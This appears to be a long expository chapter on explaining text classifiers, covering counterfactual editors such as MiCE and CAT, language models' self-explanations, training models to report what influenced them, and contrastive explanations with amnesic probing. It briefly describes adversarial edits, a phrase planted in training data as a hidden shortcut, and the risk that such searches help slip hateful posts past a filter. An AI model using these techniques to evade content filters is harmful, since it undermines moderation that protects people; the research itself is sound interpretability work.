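The benchmark also measures each model's sensitivity to a concept by adding up the absolute changes in its predicted probabilities. Toker and colleagues report that GPT-4o and Llama-3.1 react less than the specially trained models, particularly to race, gender and age. They believe that the developers of GPT-4o and Llama-3.1 trained them not to react to such attributes. The figures for job applicants fit this explanation, with GPT-4o's sensitivity to gender at 0.21, compared with 0.36 to 0.43 for the specially trained models.

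Other figures fit it less well. In the data on violence against nurses, GPT-4o's sensitivity to race was 0.72, the highest of the five models and well above the true effect of 0.48. GPT-4o and Llama-3.1 also reacted less than the trained models to headaches and general weakness, which are not demographic attributes. A simpler explanation is that neither model was trained on the invented data, so neither had learned its patterns. The measure adds up absolute changes, so it also includes any reaction to GPT-4o's new wording. A rewrite that left every concept unchanged would show how large that reaction is. Both models date from 2024, so the figures may not apply to newer ones.

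## Rewriting a text until the label changes

Swapping "he" for "she" requires choosing in advance which word to test. Other methods start from the foil and search for an edit that makes the model predict it, so they may identify a word that nobody had thought of testing.

### The search problem

Let x be the text, f the classifier and d a measure of the distance between two texts. The aim is to find

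x′ = argmin d(x, x′) subject to f(x′) = foil

In words, x′ is the text closest to x that receives the foil label. El Zini and Awad (2022), in *Beyond Model Interpretability*, also write the problem as a single quantity to minimise:

L(f(x′), foil) + λ × d(x, x′)

L is a penalty that grows as the classifier's output moves away from the foil, and λ controls the penalty for large edits. Increasing λ leads to smaller edits, but raises the risk that the label won't change to the foil.

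The usual distance is the word-level Levenshtein distance, the smallest number of word insertions, deletions or replacements needed to turn one text into the other. Researchers often divide it by the length of the original. "The plot is thin, but the acting is wonderful" has nine words, so replacing "wonderful" with "wooden" gives 1/9, or about 0.11.

Trying every possible text is infeasible. With a vocabulary of 30,000 words, this sentence has about 270,000 one-word replacements and about 32 billion two-word replacements, and real film reviews are hundreds of words long. Practical methods therefore check only some of the possible edits, so they can't guarantee that the edit they return is the smallest one.

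### How MiCE finds an edit

MiCE (Minimal Contrastive Editing), a method by Ross and colleagues, uses two networks. The predictor is the classifier they want to explain, and it never changes. The editor is T5, a language model that can fill gaps in a text.

To train the editor, the software first computes the gradient of the label's logit with respect to each word's embedding in a training text and adds up the absolute values of the gradient's components for each word. Unlike gradient times input, this sum measures only how sensitive the logit is to the word, without multiplying by the embedding's values. The software then blanks out the words with the largest sums, between 20% and 55% of the text, and writes the label in front. The editor learns to restore the missing words from the label and the remaining text. After enough examples, it should be able to fill the gaps with words that suit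 the label, whether "positive" or "negative".

The search for an edit then goes as follows:

1. The software takes the label with the second-highest probability as the foil and writes it in front of the text.
2. It blanks out some share of the words, again starting with the most sensitive, and the editor produces 15 ways of filling the gaps.
3. The predictor labels the results. If one of them gets the foil, a smaller share of gaps may be enough, and if none does, the share has to grow. A binary search tries four shares between 0% and 55% in this way.
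4. If the label still hasn't flipped, the software keeps the three versions with the highest foil probability and edits those. This is a beam search, and it runs for at most three rounds.

In each round after the first, the editor produces 3 × 4 × 15 = 180 fillings and the predictor runs 180 times. A single film review takes about 15 seconds.

Ross and colleagues tested MiCE on film reviews, newsgroup posts sorted into six topics, and multiple-choice questions about short passages. The predictor was a version of RoBERTa each time.

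| Task | Texts | Flip rate | Edit size (distance ÷ original length) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Film reviews | 5,000 | 100% | 0.17 |
| Newsgroup posts | 7,307 | 99.2% | 0.26 |
| Reading questions | 4,934 | 91.5% | 0.33 |

MiCE's flip rates are less impressive than they look, because it still flipped 99.4% of the film reviews when Ross and colleagues withheld the labels from its editor in both stages, so it had no target. MiCE tries many edits and can change up to 55% of the text, so one of them usually flips the label. Withholding the labels did increase the size of the edits, from 0.17 to 0.37. Choosing the training gaps at random instead of by gradient increased it from 0.17 to 0.26. The training and the gradients therefore help mainly by keeping the edits small.

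MiCE edited a review of a film set in the Second World War. The reviewer praises the "outstanding acting abilities" of the cast, calls the film fun and stylised, and ends with "7/10". MiCE changed the rating to "4/10" but kept all the praise, and the label went from positive to negative.

Ross and colleagues suspected that the classifier relied on ratings in general. They took the 902 film-review edits that changed at most 5% of the words and compared each token's frequency in the edits with its frequency in ordinary reviews. The most over-represented deletions were "10/10", "8/10" and "7/10" when the foil was "negative", and "4/10" ranked first when the foil was "positive". This is decent evidence of a shortcut, but it doesn't show how many reviews depend on it, because selecting the smallest edits favours rating changes, which are about as small as an edit gets. To find out, one could replace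 the rating in every review that has one and average the effect.

They also planted a shortcut in the training data to test whether MiCE's edits would reveal it. In 10% of the training passages for the reading task, they put the phrase "It is interesting to note that" before the sentence containing the right answer. The classifier trained on these passages scored 84% on the test, the same as the ordinary one, so the shortcut could not be detected from its accuracy. But 17.2% of MiCE's edits contained the phrase. A word highlight could not have revealed the shortcut in a passage without the phrase, because it only scores words already in the passage.

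The experiment lacks a control measuring how often MiCE inserts the phrase when it edits for the ordinary classifier. Ross and colleagues normally train the editor on the same texts as the predictor. If they did so here, the editor would have encountered the phrase thousands of times in training and might have inserted it for that reason alone. Because the search selects edits that shift this particular classifier's prediction, the editor's training is unlikely to explain all 17.2%, but it could explain some of it.

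### Polyjuice, GYC and CAT

Other editors differ mainly in how much they use the classifier while generating text. Polyjuice doesn't use it at all. It is a version of GPT-2 trained on pairs of sentences to make a requested type of change, such as a negation or a deletion, and the researcher checks afterwards whether the label flipped. GYC (Generate Your Counterfactuals) adjusts a language model's internal states until its output still resembles the original but gets the foil label. *Let the CAT out of the bag* (Chemmengath, Azad and colleagues, 2021) presents CAT, which works without changing the language model's internal states. CAT finds the important words, uses BERT to generate replacements, and picks the candidate with the best total score for flipping the label, reading naturally, staying close to the original and changing the topic clearly.

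CAT measures topic with separate classifiers for 42 subjects, such as medicine, hockey and cryptography. A news classifier had labeled the headline "Movie Studios to sue illegal film file traders" as science and technology. When CAT changed "file" to "tax", the label changed to business. According to CAT's topic classifiers, the edit added entertainment and politics and removed cryptography.

On 500 news headlines, CAT and MiCE both flipped every label, but CAT's edits were less than half as large (0.19 versus 0.42). GYC flipped only 42% of the labels, on a simpler classifier that its software could handle. In two user studies with 75 participants in total, people guessed the classifier's label more accurately from CAT's explanations than from GYC's or MiCE's.

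The topics are more doubtful than the edits because they come from the 42 extra classifiers, and the procedure doesn't test whether the news classifier uses them. In one example, CAT changed a "chrome" sink into a "rust" one and listed space as an added topic. Chemmengath and colleagues explain that rust is an important issue in space exploration, but it seems more likely that the topic classifier made a mistake. The classifier under study had to decide whether one sentence contradicted another, and a sink can't be both freshly polished chrome and rust coloured.

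### Comparing the methods

Researchers who introduce an editor tend to design their own tests for it. In *A Comparative Analysis of Counterfactual Explanation Methods for Text Classifiers*, McAleese and Keane (2024) compared five methods on the same BERT classifiers, but did not include MiCE, GYC or CAT. One classifier predicted the sentiment of sentences from film reviews, and the other predicted whether a sentence contained the answer to a question. The comparison used 1,000 examples for each task.

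HotFlip replaces words by following the classifier's gradients, without regard to how the result reads. CLOSS also uses the gradients, but only considers replacements that a language model rates as plausible. FIZLE prompts GPT-4 Turbo to edit the text, and its guided version first prompts the model to identify the important words.

| Method | Flip rate, sentiment | Similarity, sentiment | Perplexity, sentiment | Flip rate, questions |
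| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| HotFlip | 63% | 0.86 | 653 | 88% |
| CLOSS | 96% | 0.75 | 489 | 99% |
| Polyjuice | 35% | 0.53 | 139 | 39% |
| FIZLE, simple | 88% | 0.70 | 277 | 42% |
| FIZLE, guided | 85% | 0.72 | 312 | 26% |

Similarity is 1 minus the normalised edit distance, so a higher score means a smaller edit. Perplexity measures how poorly GPT-2 predicts the text, and a lower score means more natural text.

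Access to the gradients helps. McAleese and Keane suggest that without them it isn't always possible to tell which tokens matter to the classifier. HotFlip's lower score on sentiment may be partly due to a 30% limit on the tokens it could change. The language models write better English but usually fail on the question task. On sentiment, GPT-4 Turbo flips most labels, while Polyjuice flips only about a third.

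Some of those failures may be the classifier's errors. Suppose GPT-4 Turbo changes a sentence so that it no longer answers the question, but the classifier still labels it as an answer. The usual scoring counts this as a failure of the explanation method, even though the classifier is wrong. A bad edit lowers the flip rate in the same way, so someone would have to read the sentences to tell the two apart.

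### A flip shows only that the edit was enough

Changing "7/10" to "4/10" was enough to change one review's label from positive to negative. Deleting the rating might have left the label positive, since the review contained plenty of praise. The edit therefore doesn't show that the review was labeled positive because of its rating.

*Axiomatic Foundations of Counterfactual Explanations* (Amgoud and Cooper, 2026) gives the example of a program that decides where to take a friend. On hot days it picks the beach. It picks the mountain if the weather is mild and she likes climbing, or if it is freezing and she likes skiing. Otherwise it picks the cinema.

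Suppose a program picks the cinema for a woman because it is freezing and she likes reading. If she had liked skiing instead, it would have picked the mountain. Liking skiing is therefore enough to change this decision, but it doesn't rule out the cinema in general, because the program picks the cinema for skiers when the weather is mild. Amgoud and Cooper call this a credulous sufficient reason. They prove that methods that look for the nearest input with a different outcome always return reasons of this kind.

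A necessary reason is stronger. It is a part of the input that can't be replaced with anything else without changing the decision. Heat is a necessary reason for going to the beach. The friend who likes reading on a freezing day has no necessary reason, because each part of the description has some replacement that still leads to the cinema. Amgoud and Cooper prove that no method can supply necessary reasons for every decision, so anyone who always wants a reason has to accept the weaker kind.

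Different edits to the same text can each be enough to change the label. Ross and colleagues compared MiCE's edits with human ones on 76 film reviews that people had rewritten to reverse the verdict, choosing cases where the rewriting also flipped the classifier. The human edits were slightly smaller than MiCE's (0.15 against 0.18), and MiCE changed only 30% of the words that people had changed. Random edits as large as MiCE's would have changed at most about 18% of those words, so the agreement is better than chance, but people and MiCE mostly changed different words to reverse the same review.

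A flip also doesn't show how the classifier uses the rating. The classifier may have learned to associate negative reviews with the token "4" or with a low number before "/10", or it may form an overall verdict to which the rating contributes. Each of these would produce the same flip. Changing the rating to "four out of ten" or mentioning a 4 o'clock screening could help distinguish some of them. Whether the network represents a verdict at all depends on its hidden states, which MiCE never changes directly.

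### Adversarial examples

An adversarial example is an input altered slightly so that a model gets it wrong. HotFlip was originally a method for producing such examples. Formally, the search is much the same as for a counterfactual edit, since both look for a small change that alters the model's output. Ross and colleagues distinguish the two by whether the correct answer can change, since it must stay the same in an adversarial example but may change in a counterfactual edit.

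Some edits are both attacks and explanations. In the experiment with the planted phrase, one passage says that all four of a man's children went to Peking University, and the question is how many of them did. The classifier correctly answered "All". MiCE added "It is interesting to note that three of them got good marks", and the answer became "Three", although the passage still said that all of them had gone. The edit succeeds as an attack, and it is also the most useful explanation in the experiment because it exposes the fault that Ross and colleagues had planted.

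An editor that only makes sensible changes would miss such faults. If it rewrites praise as criticism and the label turns negative, we learn only that the classifier can tell praise from criticism, which we already knew from its accuracy. Ross and colleagues warn, as do El Zini and Awad, that the search that finds more revealing edits could also help someone get a hateful post past a filter with a minimal change of wording.

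### Faithful to the model or to the data?

El Zini and Awad want edits to describe a situation that could really happen. They propose three measures, which they present as tests of faithfulness, and apply them to MiCE and Polyjuice on 977 restaurant reviews. They measure the distance between two texts by comparing hidden states from language models such as GPT-2.

*Proximity* concerns how close an edit is to real texts with the foil label. The formula is

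P(x′) = d(x, x′) / min d(x, t)

where t ranges over the real texts with the foil label. If the edit is 0.1 away from the original and the nearest real review with the foil label is 0.5 away, the result is 0.2. This doesn't quite fit the description, because the formula never compares the edit with a real foil review. A second calculation does, by counting how many edits are outliers among such reviews. The two gave inconsistent results. MiCE had the higher scores on the formula, while Polyjuice had fewer outliers unless the test looked at only a few neighbouring reviews.

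*Connectedness* requires a chain of texts, all with the same label, that leads from the edit to real data in short steps. Under strict settings, only about half of the edits from either method passed. *Stability* requires similar originals to get similar edits. Both methods roughly met this requirement, and Polyjuice's results were less scattered. When El Zini and Awad reworded the reviews slightly before editing them, more of MiCE's edits became outliers, while Polyjuice's were unaffected.

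Faithfulness, as Jacovi and Goldberg define it, concerns the model, but proximity and connectedness mostly measure whether an edit resembles the available data. A glowing review that ends in "4/10" is strange enough that it might well count as an outlier, yet it shows something true about the film classifier. A complete rewrite in the style of a typical bad review could easily pass, even if only one word in it changed the label.

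Stability has more to do with the model, but an accurate explanation method can score badly on it. If a classifier gives erratic labels to similar texts, an accurate method should give erratic edits. The comparison may also favour Polyjuice, a version of GPT-2. El Zini and Awad acknowledge that their distances use the same sort of internal representation as Polyjuice.

Their measures make more sense for people who want to act on an explanation. A restaurant owner who asks what would have earned a better review can't use an edit that no customer would write.

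### Models that edit their own input

A language model can both label a text and edit it, so researchers can ask it what change to the text would have altered its label. *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (Kalyvas, Filandrianos and colleagues, 2026) does this with ten 2024 models from the Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 families. Each model labels a text, is asked for a minimal edit that would reverse the label, and then labels the edited text. The models label film reviews and judge entailment, which means deciding whether one statement follows from another.

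People had already marked the passages that justified the correct label. Kalyvas and colleagues could therefore calculate what share of a model's changes fell inside those passages. These are some of the results for film reviews with the basic prompt:

| Model | Flip rate | Closeness to original (1 is identical) | Changes inside marked passages |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama, 1 billion parameters | 3% | 0.50 | 33% |
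| Llama, 8 billion | 80% | 0.70 | 36% |
| Llama, 70 billion | 82% | 0.88 | 44% |
| Qwen, 1.5 billion | 17% | 0.61 | 29% |
| Qwen, 7 billion | 65% | 0.73 | 33% |
| Qwen, 72 billion | 94% | 0.78 | 54% |

Across both tasks and all prompts, the flip rate rose by about 12 percentage points with each doubling in model size. Kalyvas and colleagues conclude that larger models are better at locating the evidence behind their own decisions.

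A high flip rate alone doesn't show that a model knows anything about itself, since the model may succeed through its knowledge of English. Someone who knows nothing about Qwen can turn a good review into a bad one, and Qwen will very probably call it bad. The obvious control is to have another model write the edits. If Llama's edits flipped Qwen's labels as often as Qwen's own did, we wouldn't need self-knowledge to explain Qwen's flip rate. Conversely, a small model that calls almost every review positive will have a very low flip rate, however good its edits are.

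The overlap with the marked passages needs a baseline as well. If people had marked a third of the words in a typical review, random changes would score about 33%, about the same as the smallest Llama. The rise to 44% or 54% is more informative than the scores, but it shows only that the changes agree with people's markings, as plausible edits would.

One of the three prompts asked the model to list the words that had caused its label, then change as few of them as possible. In 15 of 20 settings, this prompt produced the edits that overlapped most with the passages people had marked. Its flip rate was higher than the basic prompt's in 11 settings and lower in nine, so it did not reliably make the edits better at changing the label.

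There is also reason to doubt that the edits are "minimal". In an example from Kalyvas and colleagues, "The movie was dull, predictable, and failed to engage the audience" becomes "The movie was engaging, enjoyable, and pleasantly surprising". That edit replaces or deletes seven of the eleven words. A closeness score measures how much of the original text remains, but not whether a smaller edit would have changed the label.

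### Too far or not far enough

Checking whether a smaller edit exists requires knowing the model's answer to every possible input. Mayne, Kearns and colleagues (2025) made this possible in *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries* by using very simple inputs. They described people and houses by two to four facts each, turned every combination into a short text, and asked seven language models about all of them. One task was to say whether a house with a given floor area and number of bedrooms, bathrooms and floors cost more than $1.5 million. There were 1,600 such houses, and a model's answers for all of them show exactly where its decision boundary lies.

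They then asked each model how the facts would have to change for it to give the other answer, and submitted the changed version in a fresh conversation. The score for unnecessary change is

excess distance = d(original, model's edit) − d(original, nearest input that flips the answer)

The distance runs from 0 to 1, where 1 is the whole span of the data. If the nearest change that flips the label is 0.10 away and the model's edit is 0.52 away, the excess is 0.42.

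That is the average excess for OpenAI's o3 on house prices. Its edits always changed the answer, but they were much larger than necessary. When asked what would make a house cost more than $1.5 million, o3 gave the largest house in the data 46% of the time, one with five bedrooms, four bathrooms, four floors and 10,000 square feet. That description would fit almost any buyer's idea of an expensive house, so it reveals almost nothing about the point at which o3's prediction changes.

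When Mayne and colleagues asked for the smallest change that would flip the label, the models often changed too little instead of too much. In a task about people's incomes, the average flip rate fell from 97% to 36%. The successful edits were very close to the minimum, with an excess of 0.01 to 0.02 for o3, probably because the originals were already near the decision boundary. Across all models and tasks, only 15% of the answers were exactly the smallest change that flipped the label, up from 3% without the request.

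Large edits to a text tend to change the model's answer but reveal little about where its decision boundary lies, while small edits usually fail to change the answer. One would expect this trade-off from a model that cannot locate its own decision boundary. A model that could locate it would be able to change the answer with a small edit, but none of the seven models did this reliably. More capable models had no clear advantage, and neither did models that reason at length before answering.

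Mayne and colleagues considered whether the model's decision boundary might shift between conversations. They reworded the income question in 50 ways for Llama 3.3, and 91% of its failed edits failed under every wording. The choice of wording therefore explains few of the failures.

In the later study by Kalyvas and colleagues, the large models flipped most labels with fairly local edits, which seems to contradict this, but the tasks are very different. "Dull" and "engaging" are far apart on any scale of sentiment, so a model can change the label by swapping one word, without locating the boundary between the labels. No such word exists for a house whose price depends on its floor area. Nobody measured the smallest successful edit for the film reviews, so those edits may also have been larger than necessary.

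MiCE avoids the problem by running every candidate edit through the classifier and checking whether the label changes. A language model could do the same if it could test its own edits in fresh conversations. Its explanation would then be the result of an experiment, though, and people who ask a model to explain itself usually hope to avoid running one.

### Training models to report what influenced them

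A model may more easily answer the narrower question of whether information in the prompt changed its answer. In *Did the Model Use That?*, Zhou, Sang and colleagues (2026) trained models to report this. For example, a user might ask a trivia question and add, "I think the answer is X". If the model answers X, the user can't tell whether it would have given that answer without the suggestion.

The researchers can tell, because they ask the question again four times without the suggestion. If the model originally said X but says it at most once in the four repeats, they count the suggestion as influential. If it says X at least three times, they count the suggestion as non-influential, and they leave out the cases in between. A suggestion that the model didn't follow also counts as non-influential. They score the model's reports by

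balanced accuracy = ½ × (share of influential suggestions it credits + share of non-influential ones it doesn't credit)

Guessing gives 0.50, and so does always crediting the user or never doing so.

Eleven frontier models scored between 0.50 and 0.66. Nine of them credited the user in only 1% to 31% of the cases where the suggestion had changed their answer. GPT-5 mini credited the user in 71% of such cases, but also in 65% of the cases where the suggestion had not changed its answer.

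The training method, CREDIT, starts from a model's own answers, each of which ends with a line naming the information it relied on. Zhou and colleagues keep the reasoning and the answer, correct only that line using the repeats, and train the model on the result. Across four open models of 7 to 14 billion parameters, balanced accuracy ranged from 0.49 to 0.80 before training and from 0.85 to 0.90 afterwards.

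In one control, training on the same lines in shuffled order left Qwen3-8B at 0.50, so learning the format wasn't enough. The results look less impressive beside a second control, a rule that credits the user whenever the answer matches the suggestion. This rule scores between 0.76 and 0.89 without using a model, mainly because models seldom give a wrong answer that someone has suggested unless the suggestion influenced them.

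The fairer test therefore uses only answers that agree with the suggestion, where that rule is bound to score 0.50. On this test, the training raised Qwen3-8B from 0.49 to 0.77, Qwen3-14B from 0.68 to 0.82 and a small DeepSeek model from 0.64 to 0.74. This improvement can't come from comparing the answer with the suggestion.

It needn't come from introspection either, and Zhou and colleagues don't claim that it does. A model could learn that people tend to need help with obscure questions and credit the user on those. The reports also depend on what the training covered. After training on user suggestions alone, Qwen3-8B's score for reporting a search tool's influence fell from 0.72 to 0.53. Training on four kinds of information raised the score to 0.84 and helped with some kinds the model had not seen, but made almost no difference for notes in the system prompt (the developer's standing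 instructions to the model).

Even after the full training, Qwen3-8B was wrong in about one case in six. Its reasoning often contains a draft of the final line, and the final line contradicted the draft in 26% of those cases, up from 2% before training. For high-stakes uses, Zhou and colleagues recommend also rerunning the model without the information in question.

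## Why dentist rather than surgeon: comparing two labels in an occupation classifier

Rewriting a text shows which changes would produce the foil, but it shows less about how the classifier weighed the original words. Jacovi and colleagues start from the network's last step, which turns a hidden state into one logit per label. Their main example is a version of RoBERTa that classifies short biographies into 27 occupations with 87.5% accuracy.

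One biography describes a Dr Ismaili, who has 25 years of experience, works with a medical centre and specialises in "Oral and Maxillofacial Surgery". Almost any of the medical words can explain why he is a dentist rather than an accountant. When the alternative is surgeon, "Surgery" supports the surgeon label and "Oral" becomes much more important in explaining why he is a dentist.

### Keeping only the difference between two labels

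If w_t is the target's row of weights in the last layer and w_f the foil's, the gap between the two logits is

w_t · h − w_f · h = (w_t − w_f) · h = u · h

The vector u is the difference between the two rows. The classifier prefers the target to the foil whenever u · h is positive. Any part of h at right angles to u adds the same amount to both logits, so it can't favour either label. Jacovi and colleagues discard that part by projecting h onto u:

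C(h) = (u · h ÷ u · u) × u

Suppose the target's weights are (2, 1), the foil's are (1, 2) and the hidden state h is (3, 1). Then u, the target's weights minus the foil's, is (1, −1). Since u · h and u · u are both 2, the projected state is also (1, −1).

| | Numbers | Target logit | Foil logit | Gap |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Original hidden state | (3, 1) | 7 | 5 | 2 |
| Projected onto u | (1, −1) | 1 | −1 | 2 |
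| Discarded part | (2, 2) | 6 | 6 | 0 |

Discarding the other directions lowers both logits by 6 here, although a footnote in the paper says it doesn't influence them. The gap between the logits stays the same, which is enough for comparing the two labels because the gap alone determines how they divide their combined probability.

Keeping only one contrast can change the probabilities of other labels. The logit of a third label with weights (1, 1) would fall from 4 to 0, but its probability would rise from about 4% to about 24%. Jacovi and colleagues measure how much the whole set of probabilities changes when only one contrast remains. For biographies that the model labels "attorney", keeping only the contrast with "DJ" changes the probabilities relatively little (a symmetrised Kullback–Leibler divergence of 0.53). Keeping only the contrast with "paralegal" changes them about four times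 as much (2.20). Apparently, much of what separates attorneys from DJs also separates them from the other occupations, while the features that separate attorneys from paralegals don't help rule out a surgeon.

### Removing a word or a concept

The projection isolates the part of the hidden state that matters for a contrast, but it doesn't show which words produced that part. To find out, Jacovi and colleagues remove something and see how the two labels' probabilities change.

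Removing a word means replacing it with the mask token, a placeholder for a hidden word. RoBERTa was originally trained to fill in such placeholders, so masked text resembles its training data.

A concept such as gender is harder to remove because it may be spread over many words. For this they use amnesic probing, which Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, designed to test whether a network uses a piece of information that its hidden states contain. It works as follows:

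1. Collect hidden states for texts in which the concept's value is known, such as biographies of women and of men.
2. Train a linear classifier to predict the concept from the hidden state. Its weights, v, give a direction.
3. Remove that direction from every hidden state: h′ = h − (v · h ÷ v · v) × v.
4. Train a new classifier on what remains, remove its direction too, and repeat until no linear classifier does noticeably better than always guessing the most common value.

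The calculation is the same as for u, except that it removes the projected part of the hidden state instead of keeping it. The network's last layer then runs on what remains.

To measure the result, Jacovi and colleagues look at the target's share of the two probabilities:

effect = p_t ÷ (p_t + p_f) − q_t ÷ (q_t + q_f)

Suppose the classifier gives "dentist" a probability of 60% and "surgeon" 20%, and masking the word "oral" changes these to 30% and 30%. The share of "dentist" in the two labels' combined probability falls from 0.75 to 0.50, so the effect of "oral" is 0.25. A negative effect would mean that the word had favoured the foil, "surgeon".

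The share equals 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−gap)), so it depends only on the logit gap, which the projection doesn't change. Projecting by itself therefore can't change the share, as Jacovi and colleagues acknowledge. The same algebra applies after a word or concept is removed, so anyone could compute these effects without projecting. The effects are contrastive because the formula ignores the other 25 occupations.

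The formula also makes effects hard to compare between pairs of labels. A word that adds 4 to the gap has an effect of 0.76 if the gap is 2, because removing the word lowers the share from 0.88 to 0.12. If the gap is 6, the same word has an effect of only 0.12. A small effect can therefore mean that the word did little, or that the classifier had plenty of other evidence.

### A test with planted words

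Jacovi and colleagues first tested whether the method could find a word they knew to be important. They used MultiNLI, a collection of sentence pairs in which the first sentence may entail the second, contradict it, or do neither ("neutral"). In one version, they began the second sentence with "Indeed," if the right answer was entailment and "Though," otherwise. A model trained on this data could recognise entailment from the added word, but the word didn't help distinguish contradiction from neutral.

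They then masked each word of the second sentence in turn. The planted word should have the largest effect when entailment is the target or the foil, but not when the comparison is between the other two labels. This held in 98.5% of cases, compared with 96.9% when they planted words for contradiction and 96.1% when they planted words for neutral.

This is a good test because a highlight that didn't depend on the foil would tend to fail part of it, by picking out "Though" even when explaining why the label is contradiction rather than neutral. The test is also easy because its texts contain a word that settles the answer, which few real texts do.

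The sizes of the effects are more worrying than the rankings. When the model predicted contradiction and the foil was entailment, masking the planted word reduced the target's share by only 0.02 on average. The researchers had masked the planted word in 10% of the training examples, so the model had probably also learned to predict the label without it by comparing the sentences. Masking measures how much worse the model does without a word, so the effect will be small if other evidence can replace the word, even when the model relied on it.

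### Paralegals and attorneys

In the biographies, Jacovi and colleagues removed gender from the last hidden state and looked for the pairs of occupations that it affected most.

| Target and foil | Effect of removing gender | Men in the target occupation | Men in the foil occupation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Paralegal rather than attorney | 0.804 | 9% | 62% |
| Professor rather than teacher | 0.225 | 55% | 41% |
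| Accountant rather than psychologist | 0.108 | 63% | 37% |
| Nurse rather than physician | 0.084 | 9% | 47% |
| Teacher rather than poet | 0.072 | 41% | 53% |

Most of these are similar jobs with different proportions of men and women. Jacovi and colleagues conclude that the classifier uses gender to tell such jobs apart. A single-label explanation could easily miss this, because gender does little to distinguish a job from dissimilar ones, so its effect would be diluted across 26 alternatives.

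They also masked people's names and pronouns, which should remove most of the gender information from the text. Again, the most affected foil was "attorney" for paralegals and "physician" for nurses. For biographies labelled "attorney", masking had a slightly negative effect against "paralegal", so on average the names and pronouns had favoured "paralegal" even in attorneys' biographies.

But masking had far smaller effects. It lowered the paralegal's share against "attorney" by 0.105, while removing gender from the hidden state lowered it by 0.804. The larger drop is itself suspicious, because a share can't exceed 1. The average share after the removal was therefore below 0.2, so the classifier usually scored "attorney" higher for people it had originally labelled paralegals. Losing a person's gender should reduce its confidence in "paralegal", but not by this much, since the biography still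 describes a paralegal's work.

A likely explanation is that amnesic probing removed more than gender. Since 91% of the paralegals are women, a linear classifier can predict gender well from signs of paralegal work, and amnesic probing would then delete those signs too. Masking can leave some clues to gender in place, such as a mention of a women's college or an all-male choir, but these seem too rare to account for the whole difference. I am inclined to believe that gender matters for this pair, and to distrust the 0.804.

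### Checking what a removal took out

Elazar and colleagues built two controls for this problem. The first removes the same number of random directions. The second gives the concept's correct value back to the network and retrains the last step. If performance doesn't recover, the removal must have destroyed something else.

BERT recovers 94.1% of words from its last hidden states when the words are visible in the input. Removing the part of speech (noun, verb and so on) from those states cut this to 61.9%, while removing as many random directions cut it only to 89.7%. Restoring the part of speech and retraining raised accuracy to 97.3%, although the retraining itself accounts for some of that. A linear classifier could also find the ends of phrases in the last layer with 83% accuracy, against 59% for guessing, but removing this information did not reduce BERT's accuracy at all, so the last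 layer's predictions did not use it.

Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer (2025), in *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE*, repeated part of the experiment with less reassuring results. In two of three cases, removing random directions lowered accuracy more than removing the targeted ones. Removing information about 45 detailed parts of speech cut accuracy to 14.6%, but the random control cut it to 4.9%. The procedure had removed 765 directions from hidden states that have only 768 dimensions in BERT, so the control, which removed as many, erased almost everything.

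Newer methods remove much less. Mean projection removes one direction per class, which runs from the average hidden state of that class to the average of all the others. Removing 45 such directions lowered accuracy to 65.4%, while removing 45 random directions left it at 93.9%. LEACE, which provably removes all linear information about a concept, also passed this comparison with random directions.

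Gender had only two values in the biographies, so erasing it probably meant removing far fewer directions than erasing parts of speech did. For the paralegals, random damage is therefore less of a concern than the loss of information correlated with gender. Jacovi and colleagues report no control for either problem in their gender results. Restoring the correct gender after the removal would be particularly informative, because the paralegal's share should recover if only gender was lost.

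### Word overlap and negation

The MultiNLI results show more clearly why the foil matters. Models trained on such data tend to predict entailment when all the main words of the second sentence also occur in the first. Jacovi and colleagues removed the concept of overlap from the hidden state of a model that was 90.1% accurate. When the model had predicted entailment, removing the concept had an effect of 0.433 with neutral as the foil but only 0.006 with contradiction.

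So the model uses overlap to rule out neutral, but hardly uses it to rule out contradiction. This makes sense because "The cat chased the dog" uses the same words as "The dog chased the cat" without following from it, whereas a neutral sentence usually adds something new. In the data, 64% of the overlapping pairs are entailments, 30% are contradictions and 7% are neutral. Explaining the prediction only as "entailment, because of the overlap" would hide the difference between the two foils.

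Some cues have a similar effect whichever foil is used. Jacovi and colleagues also removed the cues that let a model guess the answer from the second sentence alone. In SNLI, an older collection of sentence pairs, this had a large effect with either contradiction (0.505) or neutral (0.463) as the foil, but in MultiNLI it had almost none with either.

Amnesic probing was inconclusive for negation, which often accompanies contradiction. The researchers therefore rewrote sentences by hand to add a negation while keeping the meaning, so that "The street is crowded" became "The street is not empty". The negation counted as evidence for contradiction over entailment (by 0.195) and over neutral (by 0.051). They did not compare this with rewrites that added no negation, and "not empty" is a weaker claim than "crowded", so some of the effect may come from the rewording.

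### What the last layer can't show

Jacovi and colleagues suspect that amnesic probing failed on negation because the concept isn't detectable in the last layer. The model may have used it in an earlier layer and passed on only the result. The contrastive direction u is also limited to the last layer, because it comes from that layer's weights and has no counterpart in the layers below.

*Counterfactual Interventions Reveal the Causal Effect of Relative Clause Representations* (Ravfogel, Prasad and colleagues, 2021) gives an example of what a last-layer test can miss. To fill in "is" rather than "are" in "The skater the officers love ___ happy", BERT needs to treat the missing verb as outside the clause "the officers love". A linear classifier could detect from any layer whether a word was inside such a clause.

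Ravfogel and colleagues then changed the hidden state of the missing verb so that it encoded "inside", one layer at a time. In the middle layers of a 12-layer BERT, this made the wrong verb more likely, by up to 14 percentage points at layer 7. The other layers did not show the predicted pattern, and neither did changes along random directions. Someone who tested only the last layer might conclude that clause boundaries do not affect which verb BERT predicts.

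Amnesic probing also removes only linear information, which is information that can be read from a weighted sum of the hidden state's numbers. Later layers are not linear and can sometimes reconstruct the removed information. When Elazar and colleagues removed the part of speech from one of BERT's first seven layers, classifiers trained on later layers could still recover it, with accuracy only 6 to 13 points lower than usual. No later layer can restore information removed at the end of the network, but a negative result there is not evidence about earlier layers.

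### Do people and models highlight different words when there is a foil?

Jacovi and colleagues motivate their method partly by claiming that people explain things contrastively. Eberle, Chalkidis and colleagues (2023) tested this claim in *Rather a Nurse than a Physician*, using biographies of psychologists, surgeons, nurses, dentists and physicians from the same collection. They asked people to mark the words in 100 biographies that explained the person's occupation. Some answered "Why is this person a surgeon?", and others answered a question with a foil, such as "Why a surgeon rather than a dentist?" Three people marked each biography for each version of the question.

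People marked about eight words without a foil and four with one. In one surgeon's biography, they marked "medical degree" and "Otolaryngology" (the treatment of the ear, nose and throat) only when there was no foil. They otherwise chose similar words. People who answered different questions agreed about as well as people who answered the same one.

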